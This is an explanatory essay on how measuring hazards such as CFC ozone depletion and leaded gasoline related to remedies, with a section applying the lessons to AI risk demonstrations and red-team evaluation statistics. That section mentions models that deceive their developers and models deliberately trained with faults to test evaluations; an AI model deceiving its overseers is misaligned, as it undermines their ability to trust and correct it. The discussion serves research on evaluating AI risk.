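# Measuring technological hazards before fixing them, and what the history implies for AI risk demonstrations

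## What measuring a hazard can and cannot do

Scientists have often measured the harm from a technology years or decades before anyone reduced it. That history bears on whether showing that a technology is dangerous brings a remedy closer. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now publish tests to try to show that a system can or will do something dangerous, and people in the field disagree about what such tests achieve.

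Four older hazards are documented well enough to help. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, break down ozone high in the atmosphere, which lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. Chemists described the mechanism in 1974, and governments agreed to limit the gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and car exhaust spread the metal widely. Scientists argued for decades over how much of the lead in people's bodies was natural, and countries began to cut the additive in the 1970s.

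By 1950, studies comparing lung cancer patients with other patients had found evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Tobacco companies responded with a research programme of their own, and smoking stayed common for decades. Airliners rarely crash, and when one does, investigators look for the cause so that manufacturers and airlines can correct it. Airlines and regulators also collect reports of incidents that could have become accidents.

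In all four cases, somebody measured the harm before somebody else fixed it, but that order does not show that the measurement led to the fix, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies on environmental and health hazards, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) judged that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more in their cases than a lack of trusted information. But information also mattered. They found that misplaced certainty about the absence of harm helped delay action in most of the cases.

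### Terms

A *hazard* is something able to cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so. *Exposure* is how much of a hazard reaches people or the environment. An assessor who judges a hazard correctly can still misjudge exposure to it. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), when American regulators appraised MTBE, a gasoline additive that replaced lead, they underestimated how much would leak from storage tanks at filling stations, and therefore how much people would be exposed to in their water.

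A *baseline* is the level of a substance or event that would exist without the technology. A doctor who finds lead in a child's blood cannot tell how much came from cars without knowing roughly how much would be there if nobody had burned leaded gasoline. *Attribution* means showing that a measured harm comes from a particular cause. Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers, but to attribute the difference to cigarettes, researchers must rule out other things smokers have in common.

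A *proxy measure* is a quantity that researchers measure in place of the harm because it is easier to measure. For example, they may measure lead in a child's blood instead of damage to the child's brain. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research lab of the security vendor APIsec, borrows from medical trials the condition that a proxy supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. A proxy that works in the laboratory may fail outside it.

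Finally, a *remedy* is a change that reduces the harm itself, such as a ban, a redesign or a new procedure. A warning label or a further study may lead to a remedy but does not count as one. Some changes are a remedy in one place but not in another. After the 1950s, taller smokestacks in Europe relieved sulphur pollution for people living nearby, but they did not reduce total emissions or the acid gases that travelled long distances to Swedish lakes.

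### Three outcomes and one test

Measuring a hazard can lead to a remedy, as when a regulator restricts a substance because a survey found it in people's blood. It can also delay one, usually when those who would have to pay for a change cite unfinished research as a reason to wait. The European Environment Agency calls delaying action to wait for more research "paralysis by analysis" and advises acting once there are reasonable grounds for concern. A measurement can also give false comfort by making people think a hazard is smaller than it is.

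We can tell these apart by asking what would probably have happened without the measurement. The measurement drove the remedy if it would otherwise have come later or never, and delayed it if it would otherwise have come sooner. The test for false comfort considers people's beliefs first and their actions second. A measurement gave false comfort if people would have been more wary of the hazard without it, and right to be. The same measurement can both give false comfort and delay the remedy, since people who feel safe have little reason to hurry.

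Sometimes measuring a hazard makes little difference. Trials in 1953 produced sound data showing that DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, did not work in certain groups of mothers and harmed them. Companies kept marketing it, and countries banned this use only 20 to 30 years later, after researchers discovered an increase in a rare vaginal cancer among the daughters of women who had taken it.

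Nobody can rerun history, so any answer to the counterfactual question is a judgement, and the order of events can mislead. For example, AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by a research group that studies the development of AI, records that safety regulation was already tightening and utilities had cancelled many planned nuclear plants before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979. The accident reinforced this trend, but it is hard to say how much it added. Its effect can look very large because no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades afterwards.

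### What a study that finds no harm can exclude

People often take false comfort from an accurate report that nothing went wrong. How much risk such a report can rule out depends mainly on how many times something could have gone wrong, and a simple formula gives the limit.

Suppose that a harm occurs in a fraction *p* of trials, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the odds in the next. The chance that a single trial passes without harm is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* trials in a row do so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

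(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues credit this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommend it for samples larger than 30.

If 300 trials produce no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, a little under 5%. So 300 clean trials are still compatible with harm in one case out of a hundred, which would be appalling for a surgical operation or a flight. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

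Surgeons at the time were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or lost limbs from damaged blood vessels. Eypasch and colleagues, writing for these surgeons, applied the rule to the published series and found upper bounds on the risk ranging from 0.4% to 12%. They called it premature or even irresponsible to declare such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

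People also misuse the bound in ways that overstate the hazard. It is the highest rate that fits the data at the chosen level of confidence, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes an example. In their guidance, regulators tell companies to use 3/*n* to assign a frequency to side effects that turn up only after a drug goes on sale, and this overstates the frequency for some of them.

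The formula also assumes that observers would have noticed the harm if it had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methodological guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. A cancer that takes twenty years to appear will not show up in a two-year trial, however many patients it includes.

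British officials failed at detection during the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, which veterinary scientists identified in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied partly on the assumption that cows did not pass the disease to their calves. Research to check this began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Meanwhile the government kept citing the absence of evidence as reassurance when, according to the European Environment Agency's account, "no evidence was actually being sought", so there was no *n* to put in the formula.

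Real tests often fail another condition, independence. Kaur's preprint concerns safety tests in which evaluators send an AI model a list of harmful requests and count the bad answers. Such lists commonly contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family tends to refuse the rest. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1 within each, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1.9. As a rough guide, 300 clean prompts then count as only about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound nearly doubles to 1.9%. A clean result is also not evidence about real use unless the test prompts resemble what users will send, or there is some other reason to expect the results to carry over.

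None of this makes clean results worthless, and Kaur argues against those who dismiss them. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a rate of either 1% or 0.5%. If it gives none on a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely cited set, the odds in favour of the lower rate are multiplied by about 14, which is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer would be. If the possible rates are instead 1 in 10,000 and half of that, the same result shifts the odds by less than 3%. Most of the worry about AI concerns rare and very large harms, for which this sort of test is least useful.

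A failure that others can reproduce shows that the system can produce the harm, a question that no number of clean trials could settle. It does not show how often the harm would occur in ordinary use. In the terms above, it is evidence of a hazard but provides little information about exposure.

### Risk demonstrations in AI

An AI system is *aligned* to the extent that it pursues what its developers and users intend, and *misaligned* to the extent that it pursues something else. A *risk demonstration* is a published test or experiment meant to show that an AI system can or will do something dangerous. The distinction between "can" and "will" matters because a model with a dangerous capability, such as writing working malware, may still be fully aligned, whereas a model that deceives its developers without being told to shows signs of misalignment. Some researchers look for faults in existing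 models, and others deliberately train a fault into a model to study it.

AI Impacts distinguishes warning shots from warning signs. A *warning shot*, in the definition it quotes, is a global catastrophe that reduces later risk by raising concern. A *warning sign* is any event that raises concern about a risk to humanity's survival, whether or not it is a catastrophe. Researchers who stage a demonstration hope to raise this concern without a catastrophe.

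A demonstration of misalignment could count as progress on alignment or only as a description of the problem. The argument for counting it as progress is that engineers can hardly test a fix for a fault they cannot produce on demand. Kaur's statistics give this some support. How informative it is when a test finds nothing depends on how often the same test catches a model known to have the dangerous capability, and evaluators need such a model to measure that. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build these models, though almost none report how often their tests catch them. A deliberately faulty model can therefore be useful as test equipment, apart from any alarm it causes.

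The argument against demonstrating a hazard is that it leaves the system as dangerous as before and takes months that researchers could have spent solving the problem. A field could in principle accumulate alarming results for years without getting better at making systems safe.

The critics are right that a demonstration is not a remedy, as defined above. But they must also show that it does not bring a remedy closer, and that depends on what is missing. If developers and governments doubt that the hazard is real, a good demonstration might persuade them. If they already accept that it is real but nobody knows how to remove it, another demonstration helps only if it gives engineers something to work with. If they know what to do but would rather not pay for it, the judgement of Harremoës and colleagues about political will suggests that more evidence may change little.

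### Which cases become famous

History is a biased sample for answering this question. The hazards people remember mostly proved real, and most were eventually fixed. People tend to forget false alarms and measurements that had no effect.

The published collections have biases of their own. Most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor are what the agency calls false negatives, where early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. For the 2013 volume, the editors chose the topics with the help of advisers. Readers can learn a great deal from these volumes about how authorities ignore warnings, but not how often they do so, because the editors were looking for such cases.

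By contrast, the AI Impacts list names a change in policy or practice that followed ten of its twelve entries. The exceptions are extreme weather, whose effect on climate policy it calls unclear, and the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, after which it finds no significant policy change. Someone who read only this list would conclude that warnings nearly always work. But its compiler was collecting events that activists used to press for regulation, and he warns that he did not study all of them closely. Some of the links between events and policies are also weak. For example, the list gives the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed nobody, as a warning sign behind Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops, but rates its relevance to that issue as low.

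Ozone depletion, leaded gasoline, smoking and air accidents were all real hazards, and all have at least a partial remedy, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of measurements lead to one. They are better evidence of how measurements help or hinder, because each case includes some that misled people and some that led to a fix.

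## Ozone: a chemical prediction and the instruments that tested it

The British chemist James Lovelock was the first scientist to measure CFCs in the open air. In the early 1970s he took a detector of his own design, which could pick up a few parts per trillion of some chlorine compounds, aboard a research ship bound for Antarctica. He found CFC-11, then a common propellant in spray cans, in the air far out at sea. He thought the gas might help trace how air moves around the globe. When he and two colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 1973, they wrote that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

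That was a reasonable judgment given what was known at the time. Benedick, the diplomat who led the American side in the treaty talks, recalls in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), that CFCs had passed all the industry's customary safety tests. They are not toxic and do not burn or corrode, but nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles up. The tests were accurate about the dangers they covered, but passing them made CFCs seem safer than they were.

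### The 1974 prediction

Most of the world's ozone is in the stratosphere, a layer that starts roughly ten kilometres up. The ozone there absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan were studying what rocket exhaust might do to the stratosphere. They worked out that chlorine would destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. Their finding did not seem urgent, because scientists knew of very little free chlorine at that height.

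A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, found a large source of it. They had asked what eventually happens to CFCs. Rain washes many pollutants out of the lower air, and others react with something there, but CFCs do neither. The amount in the air roughly matched all that industry had ever released. The gases could only drift upwards, and above most of the ozone layer they would meet ultraviolet light strong enough to break them apart and release chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom could then take part in two reactions:

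Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom, forming another O₂ molecule and freeing the chlorine. Together, the reactions turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine can then start the cycle again. It drops out of the cycle when it is bound into a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride, though other reactions can release it again. Chlorine could threaten the far more plentiful ozone because each chlorine atom, by a common estimate, destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

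Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If so, the damage would build up slowly and continue for decades after people stopped using the gases.

The predicted ozone loss would also be hard to detect. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that scientists expected the first signs near 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose, and a fall in the total amount overhead of only about 1% per decade. Ozone varies a good deal naturally, and instruments drift, so nobody expected to detect the change for a decade or longer.

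### Rules based on a forecast

The United States acted before anyone had detected any ozone loss. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. As Benedick points out, this threshold was deliberately low, and the government did not have to prove harm. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFC propellants in all but essential spray cans.

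The ban counts as a remedy because it cut emissions, and it was based on a chemical argument and laboratory data. It was also fairly cheap, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or sell pump sprays, and many customers had already stopped buying CFC cans after reading about the prediction. The ban did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents, and most other countries kept using CFCs in spray cans.

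The case for going further depended on how much ozone the world would eventually lose. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated this loss several times, assuming that emissions continued at about the current rate. Its central estimate was about 7% in 1976, with a range of 2% to 20%. The estimate rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

These swings came from new laboratory measurements of how fast particular reactions run, not from observations of the ozone layer. The models contained dozens of reactions that affected each other. In 1977, for example, chemists found that a reaction involving nitric oxide was much faster than they had assumed. In the models, this left more chlorine in its destructive form and raised the predicted ozone loss. Later corrections to other reactions lowered it again.

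As forecasts of ozone loss fell, so did the pressure for new rules. The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed a limit on overall CFC production in 1980, but did not pursue it. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, wound down its search for substitutes at about the same time. The lower forecasts were not the only reason. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against regulation, became president in January 1981, before the Academy published its first lower figure. But a forecast of 3% is easier to ignore than one of 16%, and anyone who wanted to wait could now cite the Academy.

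The falling estimates probably gave false comfort, though they accurately summarized the chemistry in the models. All the models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which hardly anyone thought important in the dry stratosphere. The range of 2% to 4% reflected only the uncertainty about the reactions that chemists had included.

### Halley Bay

British scientists had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since the late 1950s. They used a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground instrument that compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one wavelength much more than the other, so scientists can calculate the amount of ozone overhead from the ratio. They express this in Dobson units. One unit is the amount of ozone that would form a layer 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure, so 300 units would form a layer 3 millimetres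 thick.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring and recovering towards the end of the season. The October average was around 300 units in the 1960s and first fell below 200 in 1983. Benedick puts the loss in September and October at about 40%. The three scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs and suggested that the loss came only in spring because of the extreme cold inside the polar vortex, a ring of winds that isolates the air over Antarctica.

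The finding depended on having a baseline. According to Bhartia and McPeters, satellites had recorded values of around 200 units over Antarctica as far back as 1970, so a single low reading was no surprise. The steady decline at one place did startle people, and only a station with decades of routine readings could show it. The Halley Bay series began more than fifteen years before Molina and Rowland's prediction, so nobody had started it to look for damage from CFCs.

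Shigeru Chubachi had also measured unusually low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in Antarctica and reported it at a conference in 1984, but few people took notice. The British group hesitated to publish its own measurements, Benedick writes, because the numbers seemed too fantastic.

The models had predicted a small, gradual loss over the whole globe, but the actual loss was sudden and concentrated over Antarctica. Benedick describes a threshold: chlorine there rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 parts per billion without visibly affecting ozone, and then ozone collapsed. At middle latitudes, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss.

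Taking comfort from that record was a mistake, even for someone who applied the rule of three. The rule gives an upper bound on a risk that stays the same from one trial to the next, but the air contained more chlorine each year. A long run of years without harm was therefore weak evidence about chlorine levels the atmosphere had not yet reached.

### The satellite that supposedly missed it

Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data at NASA, deny the popular story that the agency's satellites detected the hole first and its computers threw the data away. Benedick repeats the story, saying that the computers automatically rejected readings far below what the models predicted.

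The Nimbus-7 satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. The software converted these measurements into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably convert readings far outside that range, so it flagged them as doubtful. *What did NASA know?* (Gavin, 2017), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, gives the cut-off as 180 units. The flagged readings stayed in the archive, where the team could go back to them.

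Data processing was running about nine months late, so the team saw the readings for October 1983 only in June 1984 (Gavin says August). They did notice the problem, within hours according to Bhartia and McPeters. They first suspected a fault in the satellite, which had outlived its one-year design life, but soon ruled that out. Next they looked for a ground measurement to compare with.

The satellite team could check its readings against those from the South Pole station, which had a good reputation. The station had reported normal ozone levels for October 1983, around 300 Dobson units, or about twice the satellite's figures. But the station's figures were wrong because the operator had read the wrong channels on the instrument, and its scientists withdrew the data in 1986. Readings from Halley Bay would have supported the satellite, but the British group had not sent them to the world data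 centre that published such records.

The NASA team then received the South Pole's readings for October 1984, which agreed with the satellite's. In December they submitted a summary to a conference to be held in Prague the following August. Farman and his colleagues published in May. The maps the NASA team showed in Prague confirmed that the loss covered the whole continent.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, so their account calls for some caution. Farman said in a British Library interview, which a reader quotes beneath Gavin's post, that NASA had been flagging something like 70% of its October data and nobody was looking. But the summary that the team submitted in December 1984, five months before Farman's paper came out, is strong evidence against the popular story. We can't tell from it how quickly NASA would have published a full paper if Farman had not published his.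 NASA's first full paper appeared in August 1986.

So the software correctly marked readings it could not interpret. The delay occurred because a trusted instrument gave a falsely reassuring number and the team had nothing else to check against. Poor communication made the delay worse. In October 1983 Shanklin had written to a NASA site in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley Bay. Staff there passed the letter to a colleague, but no record shows that it reached the satellite team in Maryland. That team could not have answered immediately, because nobody had processed the data yet, but it would have known whom to ask in June.

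All this probably caused months of delay, but it probably did not change the remedy much. Gavin argues that if Farman had not reported the hole, another group would soon have done so, because many were watching Antarctic ozone.

### Whether the hole caused the treaty

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a little over two years after Farman's paper. Benedick says the negotiators were acting on unproven theory, although many people assume that the paper led to the protocol. Most scientists at the time considered the ozone hole an anomaly, he writes, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. The models predicted no global ozone loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed it decreasing.

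The order of events gives Benedick's account some support. Governments had signed a framework agreement on protecting the ozone layer in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the paper appeared. In the United States, the 1977 law was still in force, and an environmental group had sued the government in 1984 to make it use its powers under that law. The terms of the Montreal Protocol also fit his account. They froze the use of the main CFCs and then cut it by half over about a decade, which looks more like a response to a long-term forecast than to an emergency.

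The discovery of the ozone hole may still have influenced the negotiations. The Vienna agreement contained no limits on CFCs, because governments could not agree on any. Two years later many of the same governments accepted a 50% cut, and the hole was the most dramatic discovery in between. The *New York Times* printed a satellite image of it in November 1985, more than a year before formal talks began, and similar pictures soon appeared worldwide. Gavin assumes that the discovery affected the negotiations. Bhartia and McPeters think it arguably did not directly influence the signing, but have no doubt that it made the public and policymakers more willing to accept the treaty's requirements.

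Benedick is a good source on the arguments delegates made to each other, but a less reliable one on what persuaded ministers back home. As chief negotiator, he also had some reason to prefer a story in which diplomats acted before the evidence was in. An unexplained anomaly may still frighten people, and Benedick himself calls the ozone hole alarming. The hole probably made the treaty somewhat earlier or stronger, but the treaty did not rest on it as proof, because in September 1987 nobody had proved what caused it.

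Industry mattered too. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes on the market in about five years if regulation made customers willing to pay for them. That September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls. American companies had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty, because they had already lost the spray-can market at home, and if the United States regulated them again on its own, their European competitors could keep selling.

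European producers had more to lose, and their governments resisted controls. Benedick recalls seeing an official European Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. He also says that in 1985 the British government, for political reasons, stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the hole. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association paid instead. According to Benedick, its members hoped that controls would prove unnecessary, but they wanted to know either way.

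Benedick writes that the treaty's original targets were beyond the best technology available, so the availability of substitutes does not fully explain why governments agreed. He credits the treaty with creating a market for substitutes, since companies now knew that demand for CFCs would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T and a small Florida company developed a circuit-board cleaner from citrus fruit to replace one of the CFCs.

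### Finding the cause

In 1985, two explanations other than chlorine were still credible. Air from lower altitudes, which contains little ozone, might have been rising over Antarctica, or the solar cycle might have been responsible. Farman thought he had ruled out rising air because weather records showed no change in winds or temperatures during the years when ozone fell, but others were not convinced.

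The chlorine explanation was incomplete, because the second of its two reactions needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the part of the polar stratosphere where the ozone was disappearing. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the missing chemistry took place on clouds, which form in the stratosphere only when it is extremely cold. Reactions on the cloud particles convert stable chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight easily breaks up when it returns in spring. Other chemists then found a cycle in which chlorine monoxide molecules react with each other, which frees the chlorine without loose oxygen atoms.

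Measurements from an aircraft could distinguish these explanations. If chlorine was the cause, the depleted air should contain high levels of chlorine monoxide, whereas rising air would lower ozone without any unusual chlorine chemistry. In August and September 1987, scientists flew a converted U-2 spy plane and a DC-8 from southern Chile into the vortex. In late August, instruments on the U-2 measured high chlorine monoxide inside it, while most of the ozone was still there. By mid-September, much of the ozone was gone. As the plane crossed into the vortex, chlorine monoxide rose sharply and ozone dropped, and even small changes in one matched opposite changes in the other.

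This was about as strong as evidence of a cause gets outside a laboratory, because it showed the suspected agent in the right place, in large enough amounts, and before the damage. The scientists announced preliminary results about two weeks after the treaty signing.

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined all the earlier measurements, reported that ozone loss extended beyond Antarctica. Between 1969 and 1986 ozone had declined by roughly 2% to 3% over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The models behind the treaty had not predicted this small decline, and Benedick concludes that they were probably underestimating future losses as well.

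DuPont's reaction is the clearest example in this history of a measurement changing what someone did. Early that month, its chairman had told a group of senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in emissions. Nine days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. By then the treaty had already limited the market and DuPont had resumed work on substitutes, so the panel may only have hastened a decision the company would have made anyway. Still, the reversal within a month suggests that the report had some influence.

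### Why halving emissions was not enough

The new findings made the original treaty look inadequate. According to Benedick, scientists calculated that the Antarctic hole would be permanent even if chlorine and bromine stayed at their existing levels. Chlorine was at 3 parts per billion and rising, and it had to fall to 2, roughly its level in the early 1970s.

A 50% cut could not achieve that, because CFCs last so long. Let *C* be the amount of a gas in the air, *E* the amount that people emit each year, and *τ* its average lifetime in years. The yearly change in *C* is then roughly

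*E* − *C*/*τ*

and the amount stops growing only when it reaches *Eτ*. Suppose that a gas lasts 100 years on average and that people have emitted it at a steady rate for 30 years. The air then holds about 26% of the amount at which it would level off. Halving emissions lowers that ceiling to 50% of its former value, so the amount in the air still almost doubles. Real emissions had been growing instead of steady, but the point is the same. Only a near-total stop would bring the concentration down within a few decades.

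Governments tightened the treaty accordingly. They agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them switch. The list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90, including some of the early substitutes, which still contained chlorine. In Kigali in 2016 governments added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), later substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases.

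The treaty also set up expert panels to review the science and technology regularly, so governments had a routine way to respond to new measurements. Whatever part the ozone hole played in the first agreement, the evidence on its cause clearly drove these later ones. Without that evidence, governments would have had little reason to go beyond a 50% cut so soon.

### Checking that the remedy worked

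Scientists kept measuring CFCs after the ban, and in 2018 they reported evidence of a violation. Production of CFC-11 should have ended everywhere by 2010, and the amount in the air should have been falling at a steady or increasing rate. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Old refrigerators and foams still leak CFC-11, but those leaks could not easily explain the rise, so someone was probably producing it again.

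Background stations could show that CFC-11 was being emitted, but not where. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using it. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations downwind of eastern China, in South Korea and on a Japanese island. By working backwards from wind patterns, they traced about 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions to that region, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by 2019 regional and global emissions had dropped sharply. Nobody has traced all of the remaining increase, partly because large areas of the world have no station close enough.

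That gap remains. At the treaty's meeting in November 2026, governments discussed putting new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas for which the emissions countries report still do not match atmospheric measurements.

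The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's statement *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The statement cites the most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, which projects that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

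The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) reports that its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons on 29 September, compared with an average maximum of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring and covered an average of 25 million square kilometres from 7 September to 13 October.

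NOAA (2026) attributes the large hole to weather, particularly an unusually strong polar vortex, and says recovery is still on track. That claim does not depend on the hole's area alone. The chemicals that cause the loss are declining, and NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. Blaming the weather could still sound like an excuse, since officials had welcomed the small hole of 2025 as confirmation of recovery. Scientists need long records to separate the trend from the weather. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), from a research institute that works with NOAA, quotes one of its scientists calling the South Pole series, which comes from the same station whose faulty readings misled NASA in 1984, the definitive baseline for measuring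 recovery.

Recovery may also take longer than the 2022 assessment projected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw material for other products could delay it by up to a decade, into the 2070s. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the executive summary of the next full assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme as published and the main report as due at the end of 2026.

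## Leaded gasoline: rival baselines and blood surveys

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who later developed CFCs, found in the early 1920s that tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too soon. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923 under the brand name Ethyl. The manufacturers kept the word "lead" out of the name and the advertising.

Doctors had known since ancient times that lead is poisonous. The open questions were how much lead from car exhaust would get into people, and whether small amounts did harm over many years. In 1922 the US Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger to the public. Midgley replied that the company had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data, and that he expected lead on the average street to be undetectable (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*,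 in the 2013 *Late lessons* volume).

Workers who made tetraethyl lead soon began to hallucinate, and some died in straitjackets. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) puts the known deaths at 13 to 15. The manufacturers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for May 20.

### The 1925 conference

Everyone at the conference accepted that the factories were dangerous, so the argument was about the danger to the public. That spring, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that lead poisoning would develop very slowly and that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead, said that it was possible to control conditions in a factory but asked how anyone could control a whole country.

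The critics had few facts about the public because hardly anyone had collected any. Most of the data came from the companies or from animal experiments that General Motors had paid the government's Bureau of Mines to run. The contract let the manufacturers comment on and approve the reports before publication.

The industry's main expert was Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired to investigate the deaths. He promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline at once. He argued that until then, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion.

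Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains that this rule left the public carrying the risk. Companies would rightly keep selling leaded gasoline if it was harmless, but they would also keep selling it during the long time it took to prove any harm. Nriagu adds that tobacco companies relied on a similar demand for proof. Asking for facts is reasonable when independent researchers are looking for them, but for about forty years there were almost no such researchers.

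The delegates also said little about alternatives. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on gasoline mixed with 30% alcohol, and praised alcohol for preventing knock. Its drawback was the price, which he put at two dollars a gallon for alcohol from farm waste. By April 1925 he and his superior at General Motors were publicly denying that any alternative to tetraethyl lead existed. The Surgeon General had meant to hold two or three days of discussion, including on alternatives, but the conference ended in less than seven hours. The delegates asked him to appoint seven experts to study the danger to the public, using only public money, and to report by 1 January if possible.

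### The study of 252 men

The committee had about seven months, too little time to expose new volunteers and wait for effects, so it looked for men who had already been using leaded gasoline. It found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio, in the region where Ethyl had first come into general use. Government doctors examined 252 men in about two weeks of clinics that October and November. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) contains the full results.

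| Group | Men | Main signs of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 | Small amounts in faeces; 12% had stippled blood cells |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 | Practically the same |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | Slightly more than the drivers |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 | More again; 15% had at least 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash in faeces |
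| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | Over 80% above 0.3 milligrams; over 90% had stippled cells |

Stippled cells are red blood cells with specks, which lead can cause. The doctors also tested the muscles that straighten the wrist and fingers, because lead poisoning weakens them, but learned little from this.

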